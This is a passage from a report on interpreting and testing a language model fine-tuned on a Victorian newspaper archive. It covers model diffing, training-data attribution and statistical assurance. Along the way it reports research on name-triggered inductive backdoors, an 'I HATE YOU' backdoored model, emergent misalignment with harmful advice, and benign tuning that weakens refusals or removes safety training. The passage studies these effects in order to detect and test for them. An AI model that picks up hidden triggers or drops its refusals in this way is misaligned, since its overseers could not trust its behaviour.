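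Delta-Crosscoder identified the subject of the tuning about as well as ADL, which needs much less compute, except that ADL did better on the preference for cats. Delta-Crosscoder has the advantage of providing separate features. In the bad-advice models, one feature controlled harmful advice and another controlled refusals. For an archive, separate features would be more useful than a general trace of the subject, but all ten models had learned something much simpler than the contents of a newspaper.

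### Reserving features for each model

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) presents the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, a method for comparing models with different architectures. It divides its features into a set for model A, a set for model B and a shared set. It fixes the direction of each A-only feature at zero in model B, and of each B-only feature at zero in model A, so training cannot turn an exclusive feature into a shared one.

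They compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, using 100 million pairs of activations and 131,072 features, 5% of them exclusive to one model. One Qwen feature controlled how closely replies on sensitive subjects followed Chinese Communist Party positions, and one Llama feature produced assertions of American superiority. In a second comparison, they unexpectedly found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controlled refusals on copyright grounds.

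They then simulated two models with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. The new design recovered more of those 102 than a standard crosscoder, but usually produced more false positives. In the real models, most of the exclusive features did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method to list candidates, to be checked by other means.

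The list also varies from run to run. Across three crosscoder training runs with different random seeds, the broad Communist Party feature appeared every time, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared only twice. A record office that trained one crosscoder and found no feature for the *Mercury*'s politics could easily find one on the next attempt.

This design may not suit a comparison between the chat model and the *Mercury* model, because the researchers had difficulty in preliminary tests on starting and tuned models. It could be more useful for comparing the *Mercury* model with the period model talkie. An antibiotics feature found only in the *Mercury* model could be a sign of leakage. Nobody appears to have tried such a comparison.

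### A model tuned on Marcus Aurelius

The published case closest to tuning on a literary archive is *Inside a Fine-Tuned Language Model*, from a newsletter and podcast series. In it, Blackwell describes how he and John Holman used LoRA to tune Llama 3.2 3B on the *Meditations*, the private philosophical notes of the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius. They trained on archaic English translations and modern commentary. Marcus wrote in Greek, so any archaic style the model learned came from his translators.

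They first trained one autoencoder on the starting model and another on the tuned model, then swapped them. At layer 22 of 28, the reconstruction error was about five times as large with the other model's autoencoder. The gap was 6.86 for archaic passages and 4.35 for modern commentary. Blackwell infers that the tuning changed how the model represents philosophy as well as style, because the commentary uses no archaic English. But he gives no figure for unrelated text. The ADL experiments show that narrow tuning can shift activations on any subject, so the gap could also be about four for a modern recipe. If it were, the commentary result would be weak evidence of a change specific to philosophy.

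A crosscoder then showed 286 active features at layer 22, 15 of which were specific to the tuned model. One of these pointed towards "shouldn", "isn" and "wouldn", the first parts of contractions. The old translations avoid contractions, and Blackwell interprets the feature as a detector for this avoidance. Another pointed towards "freedom", "holiness" and "equanimity".

The two researchers removed the 15 features one at a time and measured the effect on the model's predictions. Removing 13 of them, including the feature for contractions, had almost no effect. A literary scholar who relied only on the labels might have published an account of how the model learned to write "do not", based on a feature that barely affected what it wrote.

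The 15 features also did not account for most of the internal change. None of them was active on 78% of the modern passages, yet the reconstruction gap on those passages was still nearly five. The features explained about 35% of the variation in the gap. Blackwell attributes the other 65% to changes in the strength of shared features, but this is a conjecture, because unexplained variation could also come from noise or from anything else the analysis left out.

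Blackwell also argues that the archaic style emerged because the tuning turned down modern features more than others. It turned down 82% of the features most active on modern text, 70% of those most active on archaic text, and 64% of the mixed features, so the share does not fall steadily from modern to archaic. These percentages do not measure how much each feature changed.

The second part of the series grouped shared features that were active on the same passages, and Blackwell reports in *The Pattern Holds* that the same approach worked at layer 16. One group of 81 features was most active on passages about death and impermanence. Removing or restoring the whole group changed the predictions by up to 1.449 on Blackwell's scale, compared with 0.207 for the strongest feature specific to the tuned model at that layer.

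He concludes that groups matter more than single features. That may be right, but the comparison favours the group, because changing 81 features will normally have a larger effect than changing one. Divided evenly, the group's effect of 1.449 is less than 0.02 per feature. The fair comparison is with 81 shared features chosen at random. Each figure is also the largest effect on any passage, so a group that is active on many passages has more chances to produce a high figure.

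The boundaries between the groups are weak as well. The silhouette score measures how well each item fits its group, with a for its average distance to the other members and b for its average distance to the nearest other group:

silhouette = (b − a) / the larger of a and b

A score near 1 means the groups are clearly separated, and a score near 0 means they overlap. The average scores were 0.119 at layer 22 and 0.098 at layer 16. Blackwell acknowledges that these are low and relies on the groups' themes, but readers can find a theme in many arbitrary groups of passages from a single philosophical book.

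The most serious doubt is whether the autoencoders had enough training data. Their dictionaries had 12,000 features, which Blackwell says is about 6.5 times the number of training vectors, implying roughly 1,850 vectors. Jiralerspong and Bricken had more than 700 pairs of activations for every feature. With fewer examples than features, an autoencoder can nearly memorise its training data, and a second one trained on another model may then fail for reasons that have little to do with the tuning. Lindsey and colleagues cite a finding by Kissane and others that autoencoders trained on a starting model often transfer well to its tuned version. The fivefold gap may therefore be partly due to the small sample.

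### Twelve advertising styles and later experiments

Blackwell and Holman next tuned the same starting model on 1,200 synthetic pieces of advertising copy in 12 styles, from legal boilerplate to whimsical children's copy. Of the 664 active features at layer 22, 81 (12.2%) were specific to the tuned model, compared with 5.2% for the model tuned on Marcus Aurelius. Blackwell suggests that keeping 12 styles apart required more specialised features. The reconstruction gap ranged from 5.3 for copy in the style of old Hollywood to 15.2 for the children's copy.

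The shared features did not form one group per style. The largest group was most active on Southern, heritage, Hollywood, suburban-dad and wellness copy, which Blackwell describes as warm and narrative. Technology start-up copy was grouped with children's copy, perhaps because both use short declarative sentences. The silhouette score was only 0.061, so another way of grouping the features might give a different result. The 81 specific features separated much better, with a score of 0.439. One group of eight was active on all 100 pieces of children's copy and only 13 other pieces.

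A newspaper also mixes styles, so a similar analysis might show whether the *Mercury* model processes inquests and police reports the same way. Real genres would probably be harder to separate than synthetic copy written to sound distinctive. Good separation also did not guarantee an effect on the predictions, since one tightly linked group of 11 specific features changed them by no more than 0.008 on any passage.

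In a later set of experiments, the pair tuned Llama models of three sizes on four kinds of text. Blackwell, in *Fine Tuning Lora*, argues that internal change does not predict changes in output, on the strength of these results for the largest model, which has 70 billion weights:

| Training text | Reconstruction gap | Divergence of next-word predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising copy | 340 | 0.478 |
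| Seneca's letters | 99.5 | 1.24 |
| Marcus Aurelius | 77.1 | 0.72 |
| Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers | 39.8 | 1.41 |

The rank correlation between the two measures is −0.80, but with only four models, a correlation at least that strong in either direction would arise by chance a third of the time. Across all 12 models it was +0.71, which Blackwell attributes to the larger models scoring higher on both measures. The advertising model is still a useful warning, because its next-word predictions changed least but its reconstruction gap was by far the largest.

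These experiments also included a control that the Marcus Aurelius comparison needed. Returning the Alpaca model's changed features to their starting values partly reversed the change in its predictions, while doing the same to an equal number of random features had no effect. The series has not been peer reviewed, and nobody outside the pair appears to have repeated the work. The published accounts differ in places. Blackwell first reported that three of the six specific features at layer 16 had an effect, but later reported four in an article that he corrected in March 2026.

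### From a label to a tested claim

A feature's label is a guess based on a few passages, usually those on which the feature is most active. One feature that Bricken and colleagues found for the word "HATE" was also active on "my" in a love poem and on the hyphen in "Non-Sequitur". The logit lens can also mislead. Researchers writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread note that features often look alike in both their most active passages and their logit lens results but affect the output differently.

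Suppose a crosscoder finds a feature with a ratio of 0.97 that is most active on police-court reports, and the staff label it "moral judgement of crowds". They could ask the *Mercury* model about the 1847 disturbance, stop just before the word "disorderly", and remove the feature's contribution:

new activation = activation − feature strength × tᵢ

If removing the feature lowered the probability of "disorderly" from 0.3 to 0.1 (invented figures), the feature helped to produce the word. The staff should then remove other features of similar strength to check that the drop is specific to this one. They should also try removing this feature on market reports, where it should make little difference. Adding the feature to replies about modern crowds would test whether its label is too narrow.

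If the probability did not fall, the label could still be correct, because other features may carry the same information. In the "I HATE YOU" model, setting one feature to zero did not stop the behaviour, but setting the ten most similar features to zero did. Some of Blackwell's 13 features may likewise have an effect only when removed together with others. His measurements also concern individual words, so, as he points out, they would miss a change in how the model sustains an argument over several sentences.

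### What a humanities group would need

The group would need the weights of both models and a great deal of text. The *Mercury*, with its invented length of about 130 million words, would match the amount of text used to train the published crosscoders. But the training text should also include web pages and conversations, because features specific to the newspaper are easier to recognise when there is other text to compare them with.

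Saving both models' activations at one layer for 100 million tokens would take about 1.6 terabytes, if each activation has 4,096 entries stored at two bytes each. Software can avoid this storage by computing the activations during training. A crosscoder with 131,072 features would have about 2.1 billion weights, while one with 20,000 features, the upper end of the range Kassem and colleagues used, would have about 330 million. For the smaller crosscoder, running the two language models over the text would probably take more computation than training the crosscoder itself. Training it three times to see which features recur would add to the computation.

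A group without those resources could look for an existing autoencoder for its starting model, run both models' activations through it, and list the features whose strengths differ most between the two on *Mercury* articles. The old autoencoder would probably miss any entirely new direction that the tuning created. The group could practice with *[Replication] Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, an Alignment Forum post describing an attempt to reproduce the staged method on TinyStories-33M, which has only about 33 million weights.

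The project needs someone who can train and check these networks, and someone else who knows the period. A modern language model can label thousands of features quickly, but it might call a feature "prejudice against the poor" where a historian would recognise the stock phrases of police-court reporting. The historian should read passages from across the feature's range of activation strengths, including some where it is barely active, and write down what the label predicts before anyone removes the feature.

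## Effects outside the corpus and the training texts that cause them

The record office tuned its model to answer questions about a newspaper, but readers will also ask it about other subjects. Tuning on a narrow set of texts can change a model's answers on subjects the texts never mention. The most relevant example for an archive is a model tuned on a list of birds.

### Archaic bird names

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, tuned models on short exchanges in which a user asks for a bird species and the model names one. Every answer was one of 208 now-obsolete names from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838), such as "Arctic Yager". After this training, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered questions on quite different subjects as if it were the nineteenth century. The questions included which diseases to worry about most and which inventions would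 change everyday life over the next twenty years.

When Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment with two open-weight models, the effect was much weaker in Google's Gemma 3 4B and not significant in Qwen3-8B (*Homeopathic Learning*, 2026). They also added a second set of examples for contrast. Requests answered with an out-of-use name began with "Michael:", while requests answered with a current name began with "James:" or "Alice:". They then asked ten general questions, such as how many states the US has, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 label each answer as ordinary or nineteenth-century.

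Fine-tuned on only 600 out-of-use names, Qwen gave nineteenth-century answers to "Michael" about 8% of the time. Adding 20,000 examples with current names raised the rate to 71.9% in Qwen and 77.3% in Gemma, but the rate for "James" and "Alice" stayed at or below 6.1%. The extra training steps don't explain the rise, because Gemma reached only 7.7% after equally long training on the same total number of examples, of which only 100 had out-of-use names.

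Clarke and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on the old names has no way to tell whether they go with "Michael" or with questions about birds. The current names settle the matter, because they show the same question with a different user and a modern answer. The kind of contrasting text mattered a great deal:

| Text added to the out-of-use names | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
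| Current names for the same birds | 60.1% | 74.3% |
| Names from Audubon's book that are still in use | 39.8% | 32.0% |
| Other current bird names | 41.0% | 45.7% |
| General instructions and answers | 0.5% or less | 0.5% or less |

The first three rows come from training sets of 5,000 examples, 200 of them with names no longer in use. The last row comes from separate runs with sets of various sizes. Even small mistakes in the contrasting text may affect the result. The list of current names for the same birds gave the wrong species in five places. Qwen's rate rose to 77.5% after the researchers corrected these errors, although some of the increase could be due to chance.

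These percentages probably overstate how often the models adopted a consistent outlook. When a person checked 220 of Gemma's answers that Claude had labelled nineteenth-century, only 55.5% had a coherent period persona. Many of the others contained only archaic fragments. A stricter reader accepted 27.5% of a smaller sample, of which the first reader had accepted 47.5%. The researchers also left out any run in which the persona appeared in 10% or more of the answers to questions without a name. This excluded the runs in which the effect had spread most widely, so the published averages make it look more tightly tied to "Michael" than it was across all runs.

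The bird names are much simpler than a newspaper, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on a full archive. But the result bears on the common practice of labelling training data by source. Suppose the record office began every *Mercury* pair with the label "Wexcombe Mercury" and mixed in unlabelled pairs from a modern newspaper. The model might learn to take a Victorian view of any subject whenever the label appeared. A test with only unlabelled questions would miss this, so the staff should ask questions about modern life both with and without the label.

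### How far a habit spreads

The spread of a habit to other subjects is partly predictable. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, tuned five open models to give unsafe advice or to flatter the user excessively. Each model learned the habit on one subject, and the researchers measured how often it appeared there and on other subjects. The two rates followed this relationship:

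Φ⁻¹(rate on another subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. With invented values of −1 for α and 0.6 for β, a habit that appeared in 50% of answers on the training subject would appear in about 16% of answers on the other subject, and one that appeared in 84% would appear in about 34%.

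For each of 14 pairs of subjects, a single line accounted for at least 90% of the variation across all five models. The line was less reliable at predicting a model that the researchers had left out of the fit. The median R² for these predictions, where 1 is perfect, was 0.94 for flattery but only 0.67 for unsafe advice.

Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved models along the same line, so the habit spread less only because the model had learned it less well. Training only the last few layers worked better for unsafe advice that spread from medicine to do-it-yourself. The slope β was 0.37 when Mukherjee and colleagues trained the last three layers and 0.63 when they trained the first three. For flattery, the choice of layers made almost no difference. The record office could try applying LoRA only to late layers, but a Victorian outlook may not spread the way either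 habit did.

Researchers disagree about what determines the spread. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that it depends on how close a question is to the training data in the starting model's internal representation. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmful answers averaged −0.73. If so, the *Mercury* model's contempt for crowds would show up more in answers about a modern protest than in answers about baking. The paper also argues that such models have not taken on a new persona.

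*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), by contrast, explains the spread by personas. In tests of four behaviours on two models, a behaviour learned in a particular context spread less if that context was further from the model's usual persona. Both explanations can be partly right, because the first concerns the reader's question and the second the context of training. The persona explanation would be a reason to label the *Mercury* pairs clearly as Victorian. However, the experiments marked context with fixed prefixes, so it remains open whether the pattern holds when only the language of a text marks its context.

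Facts learned through tuning may generalize much less than habits do. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) found that models often generalized more flexibly from information in the prompt than from the same information learned through tuning. The *Mercury* model could therefore write in a Victorian tone on every subject and still fail to connect two articles about the same magistrate.

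Reading the 20,000 pairs beforehand would probably not be enough to predict such effects. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026), machine-learning researchers who examined training data correctly predicted a side effect in 63% of trials, compared with 50% expected by guessing.

### Forgetting, false statements and weakened refusals

Tuning can also damage abilities unrelated to the archive. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) shows how much the loss can depend on a model's earlier training. On 59 competition mathematics problems, the score of a model trained on repeated solutions fell from 69.9% to 22.0% after only twenty updates of general instruction tuning, while that of a version trained on solutions only once rose from 69.5% to 70.8%.

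The two versions scored almost equally well before the extra tuning, so those scores did not reveal the risk. A model without earlier drilling can also get worse. In another test, an untuned model with 35 billion weights fell from 96.0% to 48.1% after the same brief treatment. The *Mercury* tuning would take far more than twenty updates, since one pass through 20,000 pairs takes 625 updates at 32 pairs each. The staff should test both of their models on whatever else readers will need, such as adding up sums in pounds, shillings and pence or reading a table.

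A second risk is that the model becomes more likely to make unfounded claims. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) found in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* that models were slow to learn unfamiliar facts through tuning. Once the models had learned these facts, they made more false statements about things they had previously got right.

A local newspaper is full of facts that are unfamiliar to the model, and training on them can teach it to invent answers. The *Mercury* pairs reduce this risk because each one includes the article, so the model can take the answer from the prompt. Training on the questions and answers alone would have taught the model to name Wexcombe aldermen who were absent from its earlier training data. The staff can test for the problem by asking each model who was mayor in 1903, four years after the archive ends, and counting how often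 it invents a name.

An open-ended comparison of the two models' answers can also reveal such errors. One comparison in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) produced a list of suspected differences that included invented titles, wrong years and contradictory dates in the second model's answers. The list doesn't show why these errors became more common.

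Harmless training data can also weaken a chat model's refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that models complied with more harmful requests after tuning on ordinary instructions. A later forum post, *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, urges care in measuring related effects. A small Qwen model tuned on several ordinary datasets appeared broadly misaligned under the usual automatic test, but the researchers read its answers and found that the test overestimated the problem.

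Refusals are another reason for the record office to read the answers. The chat model may refuse to summarise an inquest into a poisoning, and staff would want tuning to fix that without making the model willing to tell a reader how to obtain the poison today. A single refusal rate would combine the two, so staff should count refusals of archival questions separately from refusals of dangerous modern requests.

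### Tuning with and without a group of texts

Suppose the *Mercury* model calls modern football supporters "the disorderly classes", and stops when the staff remove the LoRA matrices. The tuning is responsible, but any of the 20,000 training pairs could have contributed. The most direct way to find out which ones did is to retrain without some of them.

Underwood and colleagues propose this kind of experiment for literary history in their study of anachronism. Their example is the New Woman novel, a late-Victorian genre about women who resisted conventional ideas of marriage. The genre plausibly changed attitudes to marriage, but how much is hard to observe. A scholar could tune models with and without a particular group of writers' works, then measure how the models' behaviour differs. Underwood and colleagues did not run this experiment, so the following version and its figures are invented.

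The scholar collects 400 novels published between 1885 and 1910, of which 40 are New Woman novels. Simply comparing a model tuned on all 400 with one tuned on the remaining 360 would be misleading, since the second model would have less training text and would read less about marriage. The scholar therefore prepares two sets of 360:

- Set A leaves out the 40 New Woman novels.
- Set B keeps them and leaves out 40 other novels, matched to them by year, length and how much they say about marriage.

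The scholar tunes the same starting model on each set with the same settings and number of steps. Both models then answer 200 questions written before the training began, such as "Ought a wife to obey her husband?" Readers who don't know which model wrote an answer decide whether it criticises conventional marriage. The estimated effect is:

effect = share of critical answers after set B − share of critical answers after set A

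The meaning of this number depends on how the scholar matched the novels. If the scholar matched them only by year and length, set B would probably contain more about marriage than set A, and the effect would reflect both the writers' opinions and their choice of subject. Such decisions can change the result substantially. In the bird experiment, Qwen's rate ranged from about 40% to 60% depending on which current bird names the researchers used for contrast.

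The starting model was probably pre-trained on some of the 40 novels and on a century of criticism about them. Leaving the novels out of the tuning does not remove what it learned from them, so even a well-matched experiment may underestimate their effect. Training from scratch on period books would avoid this, but five models for each of the two sets would cost $14,400, based on the estimated $1,440 cost of GPT-1914.

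A more basic difficulty is that the other 360 novels were written in a world where the New Woman novels existed, and some of them imitate or mock those books. Deleting the 40 New Woman novels from the corpus leaves these responses in place, though nobody would have written them if the New Woman novel had never existed. The experiment can measure what the 40 books contribute to a model, but it provides only indirect evidence of how they affected their readers.

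For the *Mercury*, the staff could leave out the 60 (an invented number) police-court reports that contain "the disorderly classes" and compare the result with leaving out 60 similar reports that don't. They should remove the reports as a group, because if all 60 taught the phrase, leaving out any one would probably change nothing, and the staff could conclude that none mattered. Newspapers also copied from one another, so the same wording may remain in articles that a search missed because of a scanning error.

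### Why several random seeds are needed

Training involves chance. The software picks random starting values for part of the LoRA and shuffles the order of the texts. A random seed fixes these choices, and a different seed produces a somewhat different model from the same texts. The scholar therefore has to train several models on each set. Five pairs of runs might give these results:

| Seed | Critical answers, set B | Critical answers, set A | Difference (points) |
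|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 25% | 9 |
| 2 | 28% | 30% | −2 |
| 3 | 33% | 27% | 6 |
| 4 | 30% | 29% | 1 |
| 5 | 35% | 24% | 11 |

A scholar who had used only seed 5 could have published a striking effect, while one who had used only seed 2 would have found a small effect in the opposite direction. The average difference is 5 points. With s for the standard deviation of the differences and n for the number of seeds, the uncertainty in that average is:

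standard error = s / √n = 5.4 / √5 ≈ 2.4

The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.7 to 11.7 points, so five seeds are not enough to rule out zero effect. If 20 seeds gave the same average and spread, the interval would narrow to about 2.5 to 7.5 points. Asking each model more questions would not replace adding seeds, because it would only measure the same ten models more precisely.

Real training runs can differ in kind as well as degree. In two of the bird-name settings, Clarke and colleagues trained six Qwen models and had to exclude one because its nineteenth-century persona also appeared when the question contained no name. Someone who had trained only that model would have reported a broad effect, although the effect in the other five was largely confined to "Michael".

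The effect can also depend on the starting model. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same tuning on insecure code to versions of a model saved at different points in pre-training. Some versions became more misaligned and others became slightly safer. Repeating the marriage experiment with another starting model would show whether the result comes from the novels alone or also depends on the model.

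The repetitions are affordable at small scale. Underwood and colleagues spent $29.50, or about $6 a model if that covers all five copies. At that rate, 40 models would cost about $240, although tuning on whole novels would cost much more. Their five copies are not equivalent to five seeds, because each copy was trained on a different selection of passages.

### Influence functions

Testing each *Mercury* pair by retraining without it would take 20,000 training runs, even with a single seed. Influence functions estimate the results from one trained model by calculating how it would change if one training text counted for slightly more.

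Let f be the quantity the staff want to explain, such as the log probability of "disorderly" at a particular point in a reply. Let ∇f be its gradient, which gives the change in f for a small change in each weight, and let ∇L(z) be the gradient of the loss on training text z. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the gradient of the average training loss changes as the weights change. Then:

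influence of z on f = −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Reading from the right, ∇L(z) gives the direction in which the text pulls the weights. H⁻¹ adjusts for how strongly the other texts resist that pull, and ∇f converts the resulting movement into a change in the word's probability. A positive influence means that giving the text more weight would make "disorderly" more likely. For n training texts, the estimated effect of leaving out z is:

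change in f ≈ −influence / n

A model with a single weight, w, illustrates the estimate and its error. Suppose the three training texts are the numbers 1, 2 and 6, and the loss on each is ½(w − z)², where z is the number. The average loss is lowest when w is the mean, 3. H is 1, the gradient for the third text is 3 − 6 = −3, and if f is w, the influence of that text is 3. The formula predicts that leaving it out will change w by −3/3, from 3 to 2, but w would actually fall to 1.5, the mean of 1 and 2.

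The error arises because the formula extrapolates linearly from a small change. Leaving out one of 20,000 texts is a small change, but leaving out a third of them would be a large one, so adding up individual influences can be misleading for a large group.

The main computational obstacle is the size of H. If the record office applied rank-8 LoRA to 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, it would train about 4.2 million weights, and H would have nearly 18 trillion entries. For full fine-tuning of a model with 8 billion weights, H would have 64 billion billion entries. Researchers use approximations that never build the whole matrix, but they still have to compute a gradient for every training text, which takes roughly as much computation as another pass through the training data.

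The estimates also have problems that more computing power would not fix. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but people usually stop tuning before that. It also requires H to be invertible. With LoRA, H is not invertible at such a minimum, because doubling B and halving A leaves their product unchanged, so the loss is flat in that direction. Software handles this by adding a small constant to the diagonal of H, but the choice of constant can change which texts rank highest. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021) found the estimates fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones.

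A badly scanned article in an archive is hard for the model to predict, so it may have a very large gradient and could rank near the top for almost any question. The calculation also covers only the texts supplied to it. If the model had already learned the phrase "the disorderly classes" in pre-training, the software would still rank all 20,000 pairs, and the top-ranked pair might have contributed almost nothing.

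The staff could test the ranking by retraining the model without the 100 highest-ranked pairs, and separately without 100 randomly chosen pairs of the same kind, using the same several seeds each time. If "disorderly" became less likely only in the first case, the highest-ranked pairs would have contributed to the effect. If both cases gave the same result, the staff would have no good reason to attribute the phrase to those articles.

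## What measurements can assure about a tuned model

Suppose the staff have compared the two models' replies, weights and activations, and now have to decide whether readers may use the *Mercury* model. A good test can support a narrow claim, for instance that this version makes a serious error in at most 1% of its summaries of *Mercury* articles, but no measurement can show that the model is reliable in general. If the staff change the model, the task, the kind of text or the definition of an error, they need a new test.

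### From a clean test to a failure rate

The staff draw 300 articles at random from issues they kept out of training, one from each issue. An archivist checks the model's summaries for serious errors, such as naming the wrong defendant, and finds none. The true error rate could still be above zero. If it were p, the chance of 300 clean summaries would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound, U, is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

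(1 − U)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

U = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

Dividing 3 by the number of tests, a shortcut known as the rule of three, gives almost the same answer. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 article with the warning that seeing no events does not show that the risk is zero. If the archivist had found one error, the bound would be about 1.6%, and with five errors it would be about 3.5%.

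Rare errors need far larger tests. The staff would need 2,995 clean summaries to bring the bound down to 0.1%. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 replies, like the harmful advice in Goodfire's experiment, they would need almost 30,000. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how well 520 clean replies distinguish one failure rate from another half as large. The clean result favours a rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of about 14, but it favours 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3, so the test barely distinguishes the two lower rates.

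The calculation assumes the tests are independent. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) applies the same formula to software that reads financial documents, and warns that treating pages from one bank statement as separate trials can seriously understate the uncertainty. If the staff had instead taken ten articles from each of 30 issues, and a badly scanned issue tended to spoil all ten summaries, they would have closer to 30 independent tests, and the bound would be about 9.5%.

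The bound also covers only articles drawn in the same way as the 300, not private letters or readers' questions about income tax. It applies to the mixture of articles as a whole and can be badly wrong for one genre. If only nine of the 300 were inquests, nine clean summaries would give a bound of 28% for that genre.

Errors that the archivist overlooks weaken the result too. If she notices only half of the serious errors, the bound doubles to about 2%. Automatic scoring can distort a result much more. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) reports that a model's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6% when the same replies were scored with a different rule for extracting the final answer.

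Staff who find errors will probably want to adjust the training and test again. They need 300 new articles for the second test, because a model adjusted to do well on the first 300 may do worse on others. They also need more articles if they make several claims. To be 95% confident that five such claims are all true, they could test each at 99%, which takes 459 clean results per claim instead of 299.

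### Failing to find a difference

The staff also want to know whether tuning has damaged the model's answers to modern questions. They give the starting and tuned models the same 300 questions, and each answers 240 correctly. Only the starting model is right on 18 questions, and only the tuned model is right on another 18. McNemar's statistic is (18 − 18)² / 36 = 0, which gives no evidence of a difference. This doesn't prove that the tuning was harmless, because a test with only ten questions would also have given no evidence of a difference.

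Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The staff first declare a margin, the largest difference they would be willing to ignore. They then run two one-sided tests, a procedure known as TOST. One tries to rule out that the tuned model is worse by at least the margin, and the other that it is better by at least the margin. In practice they can calculate a 90% interval for the difference and check that all of it lies within the margin. With d for the share of questions on which one model is right and the other wrong, the interval here is roughly:

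observed difference ± 1.645 × √(d / n) = 0 ± 1.645 × √(0.12 / 300) = 0 ± 3.3 points

The staff can therefore claim that the two models' accuracies on such questions are within five points of each other, but not within two. If they only care about damage, the first of the two tests is enough.

Singh gives a formula for the number of questions needed. It assumes that the true difference is zero and gives the test an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence. With m for the margin:

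n = d × ((1.645 + 0.842) / m)²

With d = 0.12, the staff need 297 questions for a margin of five points and 1,855 for a margin of two points. They need more if the true difference isn't zero.

Singh developed the method for compressed models, which store their weights less precisely to save memory. Across 1,707 published comparisons, the share of questions on which a compressed model and its original differed was typically about five times the net change in accuracy. In 145 comparisons the two models had the same score, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. A tuned model may well differ from its starting model on more questions than a compressed model does from its original, so the staff should estimate d with a small trial before deciding how many questions to write.

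A margin chosen after the results are in gives little assurance, because the verdict can depend on the margin. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares ten pairs of language models that direct text through their components in different ways. Five pairs were equivalent at a margin of 0.02 in the loss, and all ten were at a margin of 0.03. Treating every detectable difference as important is also a mistake. In *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, four models had detectably different scores in the two languages, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points, within the declared margin of ten.

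### Testing whether two models behave alike

Accuracy needs right answers, which many of a reader's questions don't have. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the replies directly. Both models answer the same prompts several times, and the software counts how many positions in two replies to the same prompt have the same token. It then calculates:

distance = average matches within model P + average matches within model Q − 2 × average matches between P and Q

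If two replies from the starting model matched at 20 positions on average, two from the tuned model at 22, and one from each at 15, the distance would be 20 + 22 − 2 × 15 = 12. Identical models should give a value near zero. To see how large a value chance could produce, the software repeatedly shuffles the labels showing which model wrote each reply and recalculates the distance. The staff choose the false-alarm rate, usually 5%.

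With 25 prompts and ten replies to each, the test detected compressed or watermarked versions of five open models with a median power of 77.4%, so it would miss a typical alteration nearly a quarter of the time. It was much worse at detecting a switch to half-precision numbers. After only one pass of fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of computer code, the test distinguished the tuned model from the original more than half the time, using Wikipedia prompts unrelated to code.

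The record office would learn more by using the test to check whether two copies of the *Mercury* model are the same, for instance after converting the model to run on the reading room's computers or restoring it from a deposit ten years later, than by comparing the *Mercury* model with the chat model. It would learn little from the second comparison because those models certainly differ. Gao and colleagues used the test to compare 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta had published, and found that 11 differed. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applies the test to unofficial resellers of commercial models, warns that a pass does not certify the service, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

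*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that allows for some change. The test needs a function that scores each reply from 0 to 1 for one behaviour, such as how harsh the reply is about the people it describes. The staff set a tolerance, ε, for the distance between the two models' scores.

The test works like a series of bets. It starts with one unit of money. Before each batch of prompts, a small neural network that has learned only from earlier batches bets on how the models' scores will differ. With b for the score of the starting model's reply, b′ for the tuned model's and φ for the network's output, each prompt changes the money as follows:

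new total = old total × (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε)

If the models differ by no more than ε, the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The staff can check after every batch and stop at any time without raising the false-alarm rate, which isn't true of an ordinary significance test. If each prompt multiplied the total by 1.02 with no tolerance, the total would pass 20 after 152 prompts. A tolerance of 0.01 would raise that to 306.

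Richter and colleagues tuned three open models to undo their safety training and saved ten versions of each. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time, using up to 2,000 prompts. When they compared models with themselves, it gave false alarms less than 5% of the time. They also tuned Llama on five groups of tasks unrelated to toxicity. All five resulting versions were more toxic on average, and the test detected all of them at low tolerances.

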